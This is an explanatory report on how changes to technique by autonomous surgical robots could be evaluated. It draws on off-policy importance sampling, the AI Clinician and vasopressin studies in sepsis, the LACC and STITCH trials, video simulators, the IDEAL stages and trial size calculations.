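(*w*₁*R*₁ + *w*₂*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*R*ₙ) / *n*.

A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of *n*. This makes the estimate less variable but introduces a small bias.

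Suppose the method is applied to a single decision, whether to cut early. Surgeons did so in 100 of 1,000 recorded operations, and the robot always does. Each of the 100 operations gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10, and the other 900 get a weight of zero, so the 100 patients represent all 1,000.

Suppose the robot departs from usual practice at five decisions, and that surgeons take its preferred action one time in ten at each, regardless of their earlier choices. The share of operations that follow the new policy throughout is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 100,000, so the analyst gives each of those operations a weight of 100,000. An archive of a million operations would contain about ten. If the true injury rate were one in 300, those ten would most likely include no injuries, and the estimate would be zero, but a single injury would raise it to 10%. To expect even 30 injuries among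 the matching operations, the analyst would need 900 million records.

The choices may not be independent. A few surgeons might habitually take all five shortcuts, which would produce more matching operations, but the comparison would then be partly between those surgeons and everyone else. If no surgeon has ever taken the new action, *b* is zero, the weight is undefined, and the records contain no information about the technique.

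Dividing the operation into more choices leaves fewer recorded operations that match the policy throughout. SRT-H's planner issues an instruction every three seconds, so it makes 100 choices in five minutes. Even if surgeons made the same choice as the planner 95% of the time, fewer than 1% of recorded operations would match on all 100. The method works best for a policy that differs from the surgeons at only one or two points, where surgeons themselves disagree.

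### When the surgeon's reasons are missing from the record

Importance sampling corrects for the differences between patients that appear in *s*. It can't correct for anything the surgeon noticed and nobody wrote down.

In an invented example, half of 100,000 patients have easy anatomy and half have difficult anatomy, and cutting early doubles the risk of bile duct injury in both groups. The surgeons can see which kind of anatomy each patient has, and they cut early in 18% of the easy cases and 2% of the difficult ones, or 10% overall.

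| Anatomy | Injuries after an early cut | Injuries after full dissection |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18 of 9,000 (0.20%) | 41 of 41,000 (0.10%) |
| Difficult | 10 of 1,000 (1.00%) | 245 of 49,000 (0.50%) |
| All patients | 28 of 10,000 (0.28%) | 286 of 90,000 (0.32%) |

In the bottom row, the early cut looks slightly safer, although it doubles the risk for every patient. If the records include how difficult the anatomy was, importance sampling weights early cuts by about 5.6 in easy cases and 50 in difficult ones. The estimated injury rate for cutting early in everyone is then 0.6%, which is correct. If the records omit difficulty, every early cut gets a weight of 10 and the estimate is 0.28%. A larger archive would narrow the margin of error around that estimate but would not correct it.

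### Two policies learned from sepsis records

The best-known attempts to improve on doctors in this way come from intensive care. Doctors treating sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure, have to decide repeatedly how much fluid and vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, to give. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and his colleagues at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a program that had learned from hospital records how much of each to recommend. The college's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* reports that patients were less likely to survive when their doctor's decision differed from the program's. On average, those doctors had given more fluid and less vasopressor than the program advised.

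Aldo Faisal, a senior author, told Imperial BRC (2018) that an intensive-care doctor sees roughly 15,000 patients in a career, while the program had learned from nearly 100,000. That figure measures its training data, but how well its advice was tested depends on how many patients received roughly the treatment it would have recommended, at one decision after another. The survival gap could also arise even if the program's advice were no better than the doctors' decisions. Doctors may depart from the usual treatment when a patient is doing badly in ways the record misses, in which case disagreement with the program partly identifies the sickest patients.

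Critics soon raised these problems. In 2019, Russell Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the program had learned optimal treatment. That year Omer Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski and Faisal, published guidelines for this kind of research. They advised readers to ask whether the model had every variable that influenced the doctors, and how much data supported the proposed policy.

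The Imperial team has since taken the program into hospitals, starting with a silent test, or "shadow mode", which the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* defines as withholding the results from the doctors on duty. According to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, the investigators showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors to check the program's safety on current British patients. The next study, XP2, was designed to run the program in real time and display its advice at the bedside in four intensive-care units. The stated aim was to see whether clinicians would accept the tool and whether the technology worked, in preparation for later trials. The AI Clinician has therefore been tested prospectively for safety and practicality, but these studies did not test whether patients live longer when doctors follow its advice.

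*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studied a narrower problem with better safeguards. The patients had septic shock, in which blood pressure falls dangerously, and were already receiving norepinephrine, the standard vasopressor. Guidelines suggest vasopressin as a second drug but leave open when to start it. The researchers trained a policy on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Its only decision, made every hour for up to 120 hours, was whether to start vasopressin or wait. They then tested it on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 other hospitals.

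In the outside hospitals, doctors had started vasopressin in 31% of patients. The learned rule would have started it in 87%, typically at a lower dose of norepinephrine. The rule did better than the doctors, as estimated by weighted importance sampling, on a score that combined death in hospital with blood pressure, organ function and other measures. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

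However, doctors rarely started vasopressin when the rule would have. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and who received it at some point, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule recommended. Among the 628 held-back patients from the original hospitals, the rule's advantage was 15 points, with a confidence interval from −48 to 129, so the data could not show whether it was better or worse than the doctors there.

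Among other checks for hidden confounding, Kalimouttou and colleagues tested whether following the rule "predicted" something it couldn't affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even block of time. It didn't, which is reassuring. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. A factor that strong is plausible, because the records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors dealt with it. (In the invented gallbladder example, difficult anatomy multiplies the risk by five.) The researchers themselves suggest vigilance as another candidate, since early vasopressin may be a sign of a more vigilant team.

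The result also depended on the analysts' choices. When they divided time into two-hour instead of one-hour blocks, or gave every part of the score equal weight, the association with survival was no longer statistically significant. A surgical policy would be open to the same problem, because there is seldom one correct way to divide an operation into decisions.

Kalimouttou and colleagues state that they did not test the rule prospectively and that bedside use would need randomised trials. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive-care physician, told CHEST Physician (*Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*) that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials comparing vasopressin with other treatment did not show a significant reduction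 in deaths. Those trials did not use this rule for timing, so they neither confirm nor refute it. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reported that the researchers planned to put the model into clinical use and then expand nationally.

### The keyhole operation for cervical cancer

Like off-pump heart surgery, minimally invasive surgery for early cervical cancer disappointed in a randomised trial after years of encouraging records. The standard operation for this cancer is radical hysterectomy, in which the surgeon removes the womb, cervix, surrounding tissue and top of the vagina. Surgeons used to do this through a large cut in the abdomen, but many later switched to minimally invasive surgery, working through small holes with hand-held instruments or a robot.

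Surgeons had evidence for switching to keyhole surgery for early-stage cervical cancer. Before 2018, several observational studies suggested that it controlled the cancer as well as open surgery and was easier on patients around the time of the operation (Santía, Meschini and colleagues, 2025, *Current Updates on Surgical Management of Patients with Early-Stage Cervical Cancer*). A systematic review that pooled such studies, cited in *Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer*, reached the same conclusion. The share of operations done by keyhole rose from 45.6% in 2012 to 75.3% in 2017.

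The Laparoscopic Approach to Cervical Cancer (LACC) trial was designed to confirm this. *Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that 319 women were randomly assigned to minimally invasive surgery and 312 to open surgery. The two groups had similar tumours and further treatment. The main outcome was the proportion of women alive without a recurrence after 4.5 years. The researchers agreed in advance to accept minimally invasive surgery if this proportion was at most 7.2 percentage points lower than with open surgery, a limit known as the non-inferiority margin. The whole 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie within that limit.

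The minimally invasive operation failed the trial's test by a wide margin. In June 2017, after nine years of recruitment at 33 centres, the committee monitoring the trial's safety stopped it early because of an imbalance in deaths, according to *Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer*. At 4.5 years, 86.0% of the women in the minimally invasive group were alive without recurrence, against 96.5% in the open group. The difference was 10.6 percentage points (confidence interval 4.7 to 16.4), so the minimally invasive operation did worse even at the most favourable end of the interval. The hazard ratio for recurrence or death from cervical cancer was 3.74.

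More women also died after minimally invasive surgery. The first report put the hazard ratio for death from any cause at 6.00, but the estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from 1.77, already a serious increase, to 20.30. With longer follow-up the estimate fell to 2.71 (1.32 to 5.59). *LACC Trial* (Ramirez and Coleman, 2024) reports that 90.6% of the women in the minimally invasive group were alive at 4.5 years, compared with 96.2% in the open group, and concludes that open surgery should be the standard.

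Surgeons responded quickly this time. Keyhole operations fell from 50.4% of the total in 2018 to 11.4% in 2020.

Studies of patient records gave conflicting results. A study of 2,461 women in American cancer registries, published alongside the LACC trial, found that 9.1% of those who had keyhole surgery died within four years, compared with 5.3% of those who had open surgery. A later study, *SUCCOR 10 years*, found no significant difference in ten-year survival, which was 92% after keyhole surgery and 88% after open surgery. Someone who had only the records would have to choose which to believe, and for about a decade surgeons and reviewers reasonably believed records that turned out to be misleading.

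Nobody is sure why the keyhole operation did worse. One possible cause is the uterine manipulator, an instrument that surgeons insert to move the womb, which might spread tumour cells. Another is that the surgeon opens the vagina from inside, exposing the tumour to the abdominal cavity. If either is the cause, the harm came from a detail of technique that most observers would have thought minor. A second randomised trial, RACC, is now comparing robotic surgery with open surgery. Surgeons in the trial may not use manipulators and must keep the tumour contained.

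*Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (Karolinska Institutet, 2026) reports the first results from RACC, which cover only recovery. Among 900 patients, complications during surgery were less common with the robot than with open surgery (5.7% against 10.0%), but total complications were nearly equal after 30 days. The researchers are still following patients for recurrence, so they warn against using these figures to judge whether the robotic operation is safe as a cancer treatment.

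### Simulators that learn from surgical video

Simulators let the policy carry out its own plan from start to finish, which records cannot do. But a simulated patient is hard to build, because soft tissue stretches, tears and sticks in ways that are hard to describe in equations.

In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) instead trained a video generator on recordings to learn how tissue behaves. Their simulator starts from one real camera frame. The policy under test chooses its movements, the generator produces the next 12 frames that those movements should lead to, and the policy chooses its next movements from the last frame. This repeats until the task ends. Human raters or a second program then judge from the generated video whether the policy succeeded.

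The main test used a suturing practice pad. The researchers tested three policies, each at two stages of training, on four tasks: picking up a needle, handing it from one gripper to the other, driving it through the pad and tying a knot. Every policy attempted every task ten times on a real da Vinci research robot, and also in the simulator, starting from the same ten frames.

Success rates in the simulator correlated with those on the robot at 0.72, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation ranged from 0.84 for tying knots to 0.47 for handing over the needle. The simulator overestimated success rates by an average of 14 percentage points. Its videos showed false successes, such as a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it, more often than false failures, such as a well-held needle falling out.

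Much of that overestimate depended on the training data. It grew from 14 points to 32.5 when Zbinden and colleagues trained the generator only on successful attempts, because a generator trained on few examples of dropped needles has little basis for producing them.

The evidence for gallbladders is much thinner. The researchers tested a version of SRT-H on three tasks (placing the first clip, placing the third clip and cutting the cystic duct), with three trials of each. The real robot had succeeded in seven of the nine trials, and the simulated one succeeded in eight. These totals are encouragingly close, but the two-sided 95% interval for a success rate based on seven out of nine runs from 40% to 97%. Even the suturing estimates are rough, because eight successes in ten would give an interval from 44% to 97%. The simulator ran each starting frame three times, but these repeats only measure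 its own variability and add no new situations.

The gallbladder recordings also contained successes and recoveries from mistakes but no outright failures, the same gap that made the suturing simulator's predictions so optimistic. The recordings also show people working in the usual way, so the simulator has few or no examples of the situations that a deviating policy would create, much as importance sampling lacks recorded operations that match such a policy. Zbinden and colleagues tried some unusual movements on the simulated gallbladder but present the results only as pictures.

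None of this would reveal a bile leak three days later, because the video ends with the task. The researchers describe tests on real hardware as an essential final step, and propose using the simulator to choose which policies to test that way.

### What eight successes out of eight can rule out

Tests on organs and live animals show how the policy performs on real tissue, but they are slow and expensive, so few are run. With so few tests, even a perfect score rules out only high failure rates.

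If a robot's true success rate is *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all of *n* cases is *p*ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the lowest success rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible, which statisticians call a one-sided 95% bound:

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

For SRT-H's eight gallbladders, this gives a success rate of 69%, which matches the 31% failure rate mentioned earlier. The same formula works for harms if "no injury" counts as a success.

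| Cases without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

For large numbers of cases, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases. An animal study of 300 operations would be very large, but even with no bile duct injuries it would exclude only injury rates above about 1%, three times the rate of one in 300 used earlier for human surgeons. To exclude any rate worse than the surgeons', the robot would need about 900 operations without an injury. A robot exactly as safe as the surgeons would have only a one in twenty chance of achieving that, so a maker could not reasonably expect a good robot to pass this test.

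These bounds account only for chance. They hold only if future patients resemble the test cases, and an excised pig gallbladder does not resemble an inflamed human one that has stuck to surrounding tissue. Live animals are a closer match, and a team that keeps them alive for a week after surgery can check for leaks and infections, which it can't do with excised organs. But healthy young animals lack the scarring that makes the operation dangerous in people.

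### Rejecting bad candidates cheaply

Small tests can expose gross faults in a new technique, but a few successes don't rule out rarer harms. If a candidate policy fails in one case in five, ten bench tests have an 89% chance of exposing the fault. If it doubles the rate of bile duct injury from one in 300 to one in 150, ten tests have about a 6% chance of producing at least one injury.

The company could first test the gallbladder robot on archived video. It would stop each recording at the point where the policy would place a clip, then use the rest of the operation to check whether the policy had picked the right tube. This puts no patient at risk and can cover many operations. If the policy made no wrong choices in 3,000 operations, that would exclude an error rate above 0.1%. The results would somewhat overstate the robot's ability, because a surgeon did the dissecting up to that point.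 But if a policy picked the wrong tube even with that help, the company could reject it without further testing.

A simulator can come next. Its bias towards success does less harm here than it would in a final test, because a policy that fails despite that bias probably should be rejected. Some good policies will fail too, when a simulated needle falls out of a sound grip, but a company with thousands of candidates can lose a few. Bench tests on the remainder can then use the hardest anatomy the team can find or construct, rather than typical cases, because the purpose is to make the policy fail. Live animals come last, for the few candidates that have passed every other test.

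The order of the tests matters mainly for cost and for the animals. By the end, the company should have a short list of policies that recognise the right duct, handle tissue competently and cause no obvious early harm. One policy on that list could still injure bile ducts twice as often as another, and the company would be unable to tell which was safer.

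## What comparison in patients should a changed technique pass?

Suppose the gallbladder robot's early cut is still on the company's short list after the archive, simulator, bench and animal tests. The company can learn little more about it without treating patients. Surgeons have a framework for this step, IDEAL, named after its stages: Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study. It dates from 2009 and was updated in 2019, according to *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation*. Its stages loosely parallel the phases of drug trials. But unlike a drug, a new operation changes as surgeons learn it, and its results depend on who operates.

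In 2024 the IDEAL Collaboration, which maintains the framework, published recommendations for surgical robots in *Nature Medicine*. Hani Marcus, Pedro Ramirez and Peter McCulloch led the work, according to the University of Oxford's *New guidance published to aid researchers evaluating surgical robots*. Ramirez also led the LACC trial of cervical cancer surgery. The recommendations cover each stage from the perspectives of the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system. In *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024), the Collaboration describes static evaluation methods as "redundant" for robots that contain AI or gain autonomy, and expects evaluation to become continuous.

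*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from a committee of American surgeons, summarises the order of work that Marcus and his colleagues recommend when a robot includes AI. The table lists the stages in that order, with a suggestion of what each would involve for the gallbladder robot.

| Stage | Purpose | For the gallbladder robot |
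|---|---|---|
| 0 (preclinical) | Test the AI by itself, then in simulators and other preclinical work | The archive, simulator, bench and animal tests already described |
| 1 (Idea) | Use the technique in a person for the first time | A handful of patients with uninflamed gallbladders |
| 2a (Development) | Refine the technique in a small group until it is stable | A few dozen patients at one hospital, with a record of every change |
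| 2b (Exploration) | Agree on technique, patients and outcomes across hospitals | A few hundred patients, and a rehearsal of the randomised trial |
| 3 (Assessment) | Compare with current best practice, usually in a randomised trial | Early cut against full dissection, with bile duct injuries counted |
| 4 (Long-term study) | Follow results in routine use | Registry records of every operation |

The patient numbers are only illustrations. *From scanner to scalpel*, which adapts IDEAL to AI, advises against tying a stage to a fixed number of patients, because an algorithm trained on millions of old records can still have no evidence from live use.

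### The first patients

In the first operations, the robot could dissect until it was ready to clip and then stop. The surgeon would finish the dissection by hand and check whether the tube in front of the clip applier was the cystic duct. This goes further than the test on archived video, in which a surgeon had done all the dissecting. If the robot picked the right tube in a long enough run of patients, the surgeon could start letting it place the clip.

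*Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* explains that under IDEAL, surgeons should inform the hospital before the first use and report failures as well as successes, ideally in a register open to all surgeons. They should also register a protocol before recruiting anyone for stage 2a.

Surgeons can also limit the harm by their choice of patients. In *Prospective development study of the Versius Surgical System*, surgeons trying out a robot for throat surgery operated on benign disease before cancer. Early operations can also expose faults that nobody was looking for. *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* (Jaffer, Chia and colleagues, 2025) describes one in the same robot. Slim patients are usually easier to operate on, but with this robot they were harder. Surgeons and the maker's engineers traced the problem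 to the software, which required the instruments to pivot 5 cm from the point of insertion, and the maker corrected it.

Technique changes most during stage 2a, so a good record matters most then. *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer* (Vercoulen, van Veenendaal and colleagues, 2024) describes one kept at Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands. The team was introducing an operation to remove the gullet through a cut in the neck and keyhole surgery in the abdomen, without going in through the chest wall. They operated on 75 patients between January 2021 and November 2023, and designed an online form for assessing each operation, which surgeons could fill in on a phone. The form divided the operation into four phases: the neck, the central chest, the abdomen and the new join. For the steps in each phase, surgeons recorded how satisfied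 they were, what they had changed and what they should improve next time.

The forms led to many changes. The surgeons began to monitor the nerves to the voice box, tried different orders of steps, and switched sooner to the usual chest operation when the neck approach proved difficult. They also began to accept patients with tumours lower in the gullet. Their latest change was to leave the left nerve attached to the tissue beside it, which should protect the nerve and its blood supply. Nerve damage was the operation's main drawback. Of the 75 patients, 33 (44%) had a paralysed vocal cord, although 30 of them recovered.

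But the team completed only 18 forms, so most of the 75 operations had none. The main results pool all the patients, so they don't show whether nerve injuries became rarer after any particular change. Surgeons converted seven operations to the chest route according to the results table, but nine according to the text.

In *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, Olivier, Elliott and colleagues (2025) reviewed 104 studies that followed the IDEAL framework. Seventy-six of the studies reported a total of 425 modifications. Two thirds of these were to the procedure, 94 were to a device and 48 were to the choice of patients. Only four of the 12 studies at stage 2b reported any modifications. The techniques may have stopped changing by then, or the teams may have stopped recording changes.

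A robot can automatically log its software version, its movements and when it places each clip. But a version number means little to a surgeon, so someone has to describe the change in surgical terms, such as "clips after clearing about half the usual space".

Once the technique has stopped changing, other hospitals can join. According to *Surgical innovation in ophthalmology*, stage 2b should end in agreement on the standard technique and its permitted variants, the patients to treat, the main outcome, the comparison treatment, and whether surgeons and patients would take part in a trial. For the gallbladder robot, the most useful measurement from this stage may be how often the supervising surgeon takes over, because takeovers make the later trial harder to interpret.

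### Where current robots and surgical AI stand

Few surgical robots have been through all these stages. Boal, Giovene Di Girasole and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms*, graded 23 platforms by their published evidence. Only the multi-arm da Vinci had reached stage 4. Three platforms were at stage 3, six at stage 2b, two at stage 2a, five at stage 1 and six at stage 0. Thirteen of the 23 had regulatory approval somewhere, so at least nine had approval without having reached a stage 3 comparison.

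The grades involve some judgement. Boal and colleagues put the Chinese KangDuo robot at stage 3, citing a randomised comparison with a da Vinci at two centres. A year later, *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems* (Sarin, Samreen and colleagues, 2024) put it at stage 2b.

A platform's grade also doesn't apply to a new technique performed with it. Surgeons control these robots throughout, so the evidence covers the arms and instruments, not decisions about when to cut. The da Vinci was already in wide use when keyhole surgery for cervical cancer failed in the LACC trial, where some surgeons used a robot.

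Researchers have begun to run randomised trials of AI during operations, but in these trials the AI advises while a surgeon operates. *A multicentre randomized controlled trial exploring the clinical usefulness* (Kitaguchi, Kosugi and colleagues, 2025) tested software that helps surgeons navigate the anatomy. Another trial, NCT07186803, listed on Syfrah, compares gallbladder removal with and without AI guidance. Its primary objective is to determine whether the guidance helps surgeons achieve the critical view of safety. *AI Enhanced Surgeons' Faster Responses To Intraoperative Bleeding In Laparoscopic Surgery* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a preclinical trial of software that points out bleeding.

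### Smaller stitches and a robotic hip operation

Two older trials show what such a comparison can reveal. One tested a 5 mm change in where surgeons place stitches when closing a long cut in the abdomen. They stitch together the tough layer under the skin, and by convention many placed each stitch about 1 cm from the edge and 1 cm from the last stitch. If the closure gives way, bowel can bulge through the gap months later, which is called an incisional hernia. *Small bites versus large bites for closure of abdominal midline incisions (STITCH)* (Deerenberg, Harlaar and colleagues, 2015) compared the usual stitches with stitches 5 mm from the edge and 5 mm apart in 560 patients at ten Dutch hospitals. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew which stitches each patient had received.

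After a year, 57 of 277 patients (21%) with the larger stitches had a hernia, compared with 35 of 268 (13%) with the smaller ones. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.87), and the smaller stitches prevented about one hernia for every 13 patients who received them. Other complications did not differ significantly. Surgeons also used a thinner thread and a smaller needle for the smaller stitches, so the trial tested these changes together rather than the spacing alone.

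The better technique used smaller stitches and took longer, with an average of 45 stitches instead of 25, and 14 minutes instead of 10. A policy that learned to save time would have kept the larger stitches, and nobody watching the operations would have noticed a problem.

The other trial tested ROBODOC, a robot that followed a scan-based plan to mill the cavity in the thigh bone for the stem of an artificial hip. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 74 patients to the robot and 80 to ordinary surgery. The robot did better on the measures closest to its task. The difference in leg length after surgery averaged 0.18 cm with the robot and 0.96 cm without it, and the stem was better aligned with the bone. The robot group also had higher hip function scores after a year, but the difference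 had gone by two years.

The artificial hip slipped out of its socket in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed (18%), compared with 3 of the 80 who had ordinary surgery (4%). Eight of the 61, and none of the 80, needed another operation because of repeated dislocation or a pronounced limp. In every repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon in a muscle that steadies the hip.

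Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage during the robotic operation caused the dislocations. The robot's plan covered the bone, and the accuracy measures covered the implant's position, so neither would have revealed the damage. A comparison limited to leg length and alignment would have favored the robot.

The figure of 61 leaves out 13 patients in whom the system failed and surgeons finished by hand. Leaving them out weakens the randomisation, because the robot may have failed in unusual patients. It hardly matters in this case, because even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate among all 74 would be 15%, about four times the rate after ordinary surgery. Surgeons will sometimes take over in a trial of the gallbladder robot too, and leaving those patients out could change the result more.

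### Choosing the comparison

*Tailoring study design to each stage of surgical innovation* lists the main difficulties of surgical trials as defining the operation, deciding who performs it, and dealing with the preferences of surgeons and patients. A locked policy makes the operation easier to define because every robot runs the same rule, though updating the policy during the trial would be a separate problem. Surgeons' and patients' preferences would still be a difficulty.

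IDEAL's recommendations call for a comparison with current best practice, which here is a surgeon who obtains the critical view. But that trial would change both the operator and the technique. If the robot injured fewer ducts than the surgeons did, its steadier instruments might be making up for a harmful shortcut. To isolate the shortcut's effect, a trial would have to use the same robot in both groups, with one version of the policy that cuts early and one that completes the dissection. A trial could also include a group treated by surgeons, but it would need 50% more patients. If the version with full dissection has already done well against surgeons, comparing the two versions is enough.

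Randomising patients between the two techniques is acceptable only under equipoise. Many surgeons regard the critical view as obligatory and would refuse to take part. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) that an individual doctor may have a preference, as long as the expert community is divided. The thin outcome evidence for the critical view does not create that division by itself. A fair number of surgeons would have to conclude from the results of stages 0 to 2b that the early cut might be as safe.

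Surgeons might be persuaded to enrol only some of their patients. A surgeon who finds dense scarring around the ducts will have no doubt that the early cut is wrong for that patient, and should not enrol them. The trial would then provide evidence about easier gallbladders, so a good result would not justify using the early cut on difficult ones.

Randomising individual patients is usually best, because it makes the groups most alike for a given number of people. In ordinary surgical trials this requires each surgeon to be good at both techniques, but a robot can load either version after the patient is asleep. With an overlay that colours the cystic duct, however, a surgeon may learn to stop dissecting sooner and then do the same in patients assigned to the group without it. Randomising surgeons or whole hospitals would be better in that case.

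The supervising surgeon will see which version is running, but the patient and the ward staff need not know. If the staff knew, those who distrust the robot might order more scans after an early cut and so find more small leaks. A panel should use scans and later operation notes, with any mention of the technique removed, to decide what counts as an injury. The panel can't use the video because it shows how much dissection the robot did.

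A surgical team gets better at working with a locked policy over time, even though the policy itself doesn't change. Vercoulen and colleagues cite studies in which surgeons needed 119 consecutive cases before complications levelled off after keyhole removal of the gullet. If a trial starts too early, the team's inexperience counts against the new technique, but if it starts too late, the technique may already have spread. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Health technology assessment of surgical robots*, observe that use of surgical robots kept rising even after trials such as ROLARR, in rectal cancer, showed no significant advantage over ordinary keyhole surgery. A reasonable compromise is for each team to complete a set number of supervised cases before it randomises patients, and for the analysts to check whether the difference between groups changes with experience. When both groups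 have the same robot, inexperience with it affects them about equally.

### How many patients the trial needs

Guzman and colleagues want multi-phase clinical trials for the riskiest systems, but their table gives the required number of procedures only as "X". For the early cut, that number depends mostly on how rare bile duct injury is.

Published rates of bile duct injury vary with what the researchers count. Mangieri and colleagues (2019), in *Bile duct injury (BDI) in the advanced laparoscopic cholecystectomy era*, found injuries in 0.19% of about 218,000 operations in an American database. Törnqvist, Strömberg and colleagues (2012), who used the Swedish gallbladder registry and included minor injuries, found them in 1.5% of 51,041 operations. The rate used in earlier examples, one in 300 (about 0.3%), is between these two and is a fair working figure for injuries that matter to the patient.

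If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the expected injury rates in the two groups, and *d* is the difference that the trial has to detect or rule out, the number of patients needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *d*².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided false-positive rate of 5%, or a one-sided rate of 2.5%, and the 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. Detecting a doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% (*d* = 0.003) takes about 7,800 patients per group. The calculation for a non-inferiority trial, the design used in LACC, assumes a true rate of 0.3% in both groups. With a margin of 0.3 percentage points, such a trial needs about 5,200 patients per group.

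| Question | Patients per group |
|---|---|
| Is the early cut 10 minutes faster? (standard deviation 25 minutes) | 100 |
| Does it double the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.6%? | 7,800 |
| Does it halve the injury rate, from 0.3% to 0.15%? | 15,700 |
| Can the trial rule out a rise of 0.3 points? | 5,200 |
| Can the trial rule out a rise of 0.1 points? | 47,000 |

A trial of 200 patients could show that a company's robot is faster, but most likely none of those patients would have a bile duct injury. 560 patients were enough for STITCH because hernias are common.

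For injuries, a non-inferiority trial is a better design than an ordinary comparison and needs fewer patients. If the company runs an ordinary comparison with too few patients, it will probably find no significant difference, and may present this as evidence of safety. The early cut will probably fail a non-inferiority trial with too few patients, because the confidence interval will be wide enough to extend beyond the margin, so the company has a reason to recruit enough people. The company should also have to show that the early cut is better at something, such as operating time, because otherwise there is no reason to accept any extra risk.

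The margin is harder to justify than the design. With a margin of 0.3 percentage points, the early cut would pass if the trial ruled out more than a doubling of the injury rate. A rise just inside that margin would give nearly 300 more people a bile duct injury per 100,000 operations, in exchange for shorter operations. A robot that truly raised the injury rate by half, from 0.3% to 0.45%, would have about a 24% chance of passing the trial. A margin of 0.1 points would be much easier to defend to a patient, but the trial would need 94,000 patients in all.

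Takeovers can also help a harmful technique to pass. If the surgeon steps in and completes the dissection in a fifth of the early-cut group, a true rise of 0.3 points shrinks to about 0.24. It shrinks further if surgeons step in mainly when the anatomy looks dangerous, as they should. The analysts should therefore compare the groups both as randomised and by the treatment patients received, and treat a claim of non-inferiority with suspicion if the two comparisons disagree. They should also report the takeover rate as a separate result, since a shortcut that is safe only because surgeons often prevent it is not ready for less attentive supervision.

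### When a trial this large looks impossible

A trial of more than 10,000 patients is very large for one change of technique, and a software company may want to make several changes a year. The tested version might be obsolete by the time the trial ended. Guzman and colleagues warn that excessive oversight can also harm patients by delaying improvements. They want pragmatic trials, designed to fit everyday practice, alongside traditional ones.

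Most changes, such as an adaptation to fragile tissue or a faster way of holding the camera, don't need a trial of this size. Only deviations that could plausibly cause a rare and serious injury do, and earlier screening should leave few of those.

Registries can make a large trial much cheaper. Fröbert, Lagerqvist and colleagues ran one through a Swedish heart registry in which doctors were already recording their patients (*Thrombus Aspiration during ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, 2013). They randomised 7,244 people with a heart attack to have the clot sucked out of the blocked artery before the usual treatment, or to have the usual treatment alone. They used national records to count deaths. After 30 days, no patient had been lost to follow-up, and 2.8% of those assigned to clot removal had died, compared with 3.0% of those assigned to the usual treatment alone.

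The Swedish gallbladder registry recorded roughly 8,500 operations a year during the period Törnqvist and colleagues studied. If a quarter of such patients joined, a trial of 10,400 would take about five years to recruit, or less if several countries took part. The hospitals would need the robot, but where it is already installed and only the software differs, each extra patient costs little.

The outcome data are the weak point, because a bile duct injury enters the registry only if somebody recognises and records it, whereas deaths are rarely missed. If half of the injuries in both groups went unrecorded, a true doubling from 0.3% to 0.6% would look like a rise of 0.15 percentage points, well inside the margin. The investigators would have to check a sample of records against the patients' later scans and operations.

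Randomising whole hospitals makes a trial simpler to run, because everyone in a hospital follows the same routine. *ChEETAh* (NIHR Global Research Health Unit on Global Surgery, 2022) randomised 81 hospitals in seven low- and middle-income countries. At about half of them, teams changed gloves and instruments before closing the abdomen. Among 13,301 patients, wound infections occurred in 16.0% at those hospitals and 18.9% at the others.

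Cluster randomisation needs more patients, because people treated in the same hospital share surgeons and equipment. Their results tend to be similar, so each patient adds less information. The total has to rise by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between hospitals. With 100 patients per hospital, a trial that would otherwise need 10,400 patients needs about 11,500 if ρ is 0.001 and about 20,800 if ρ is 0.01. The increase is justified for the coloured overlay, where habits carry over between patients, but there is less reason to accept it when comparing two versions of a robot's software.

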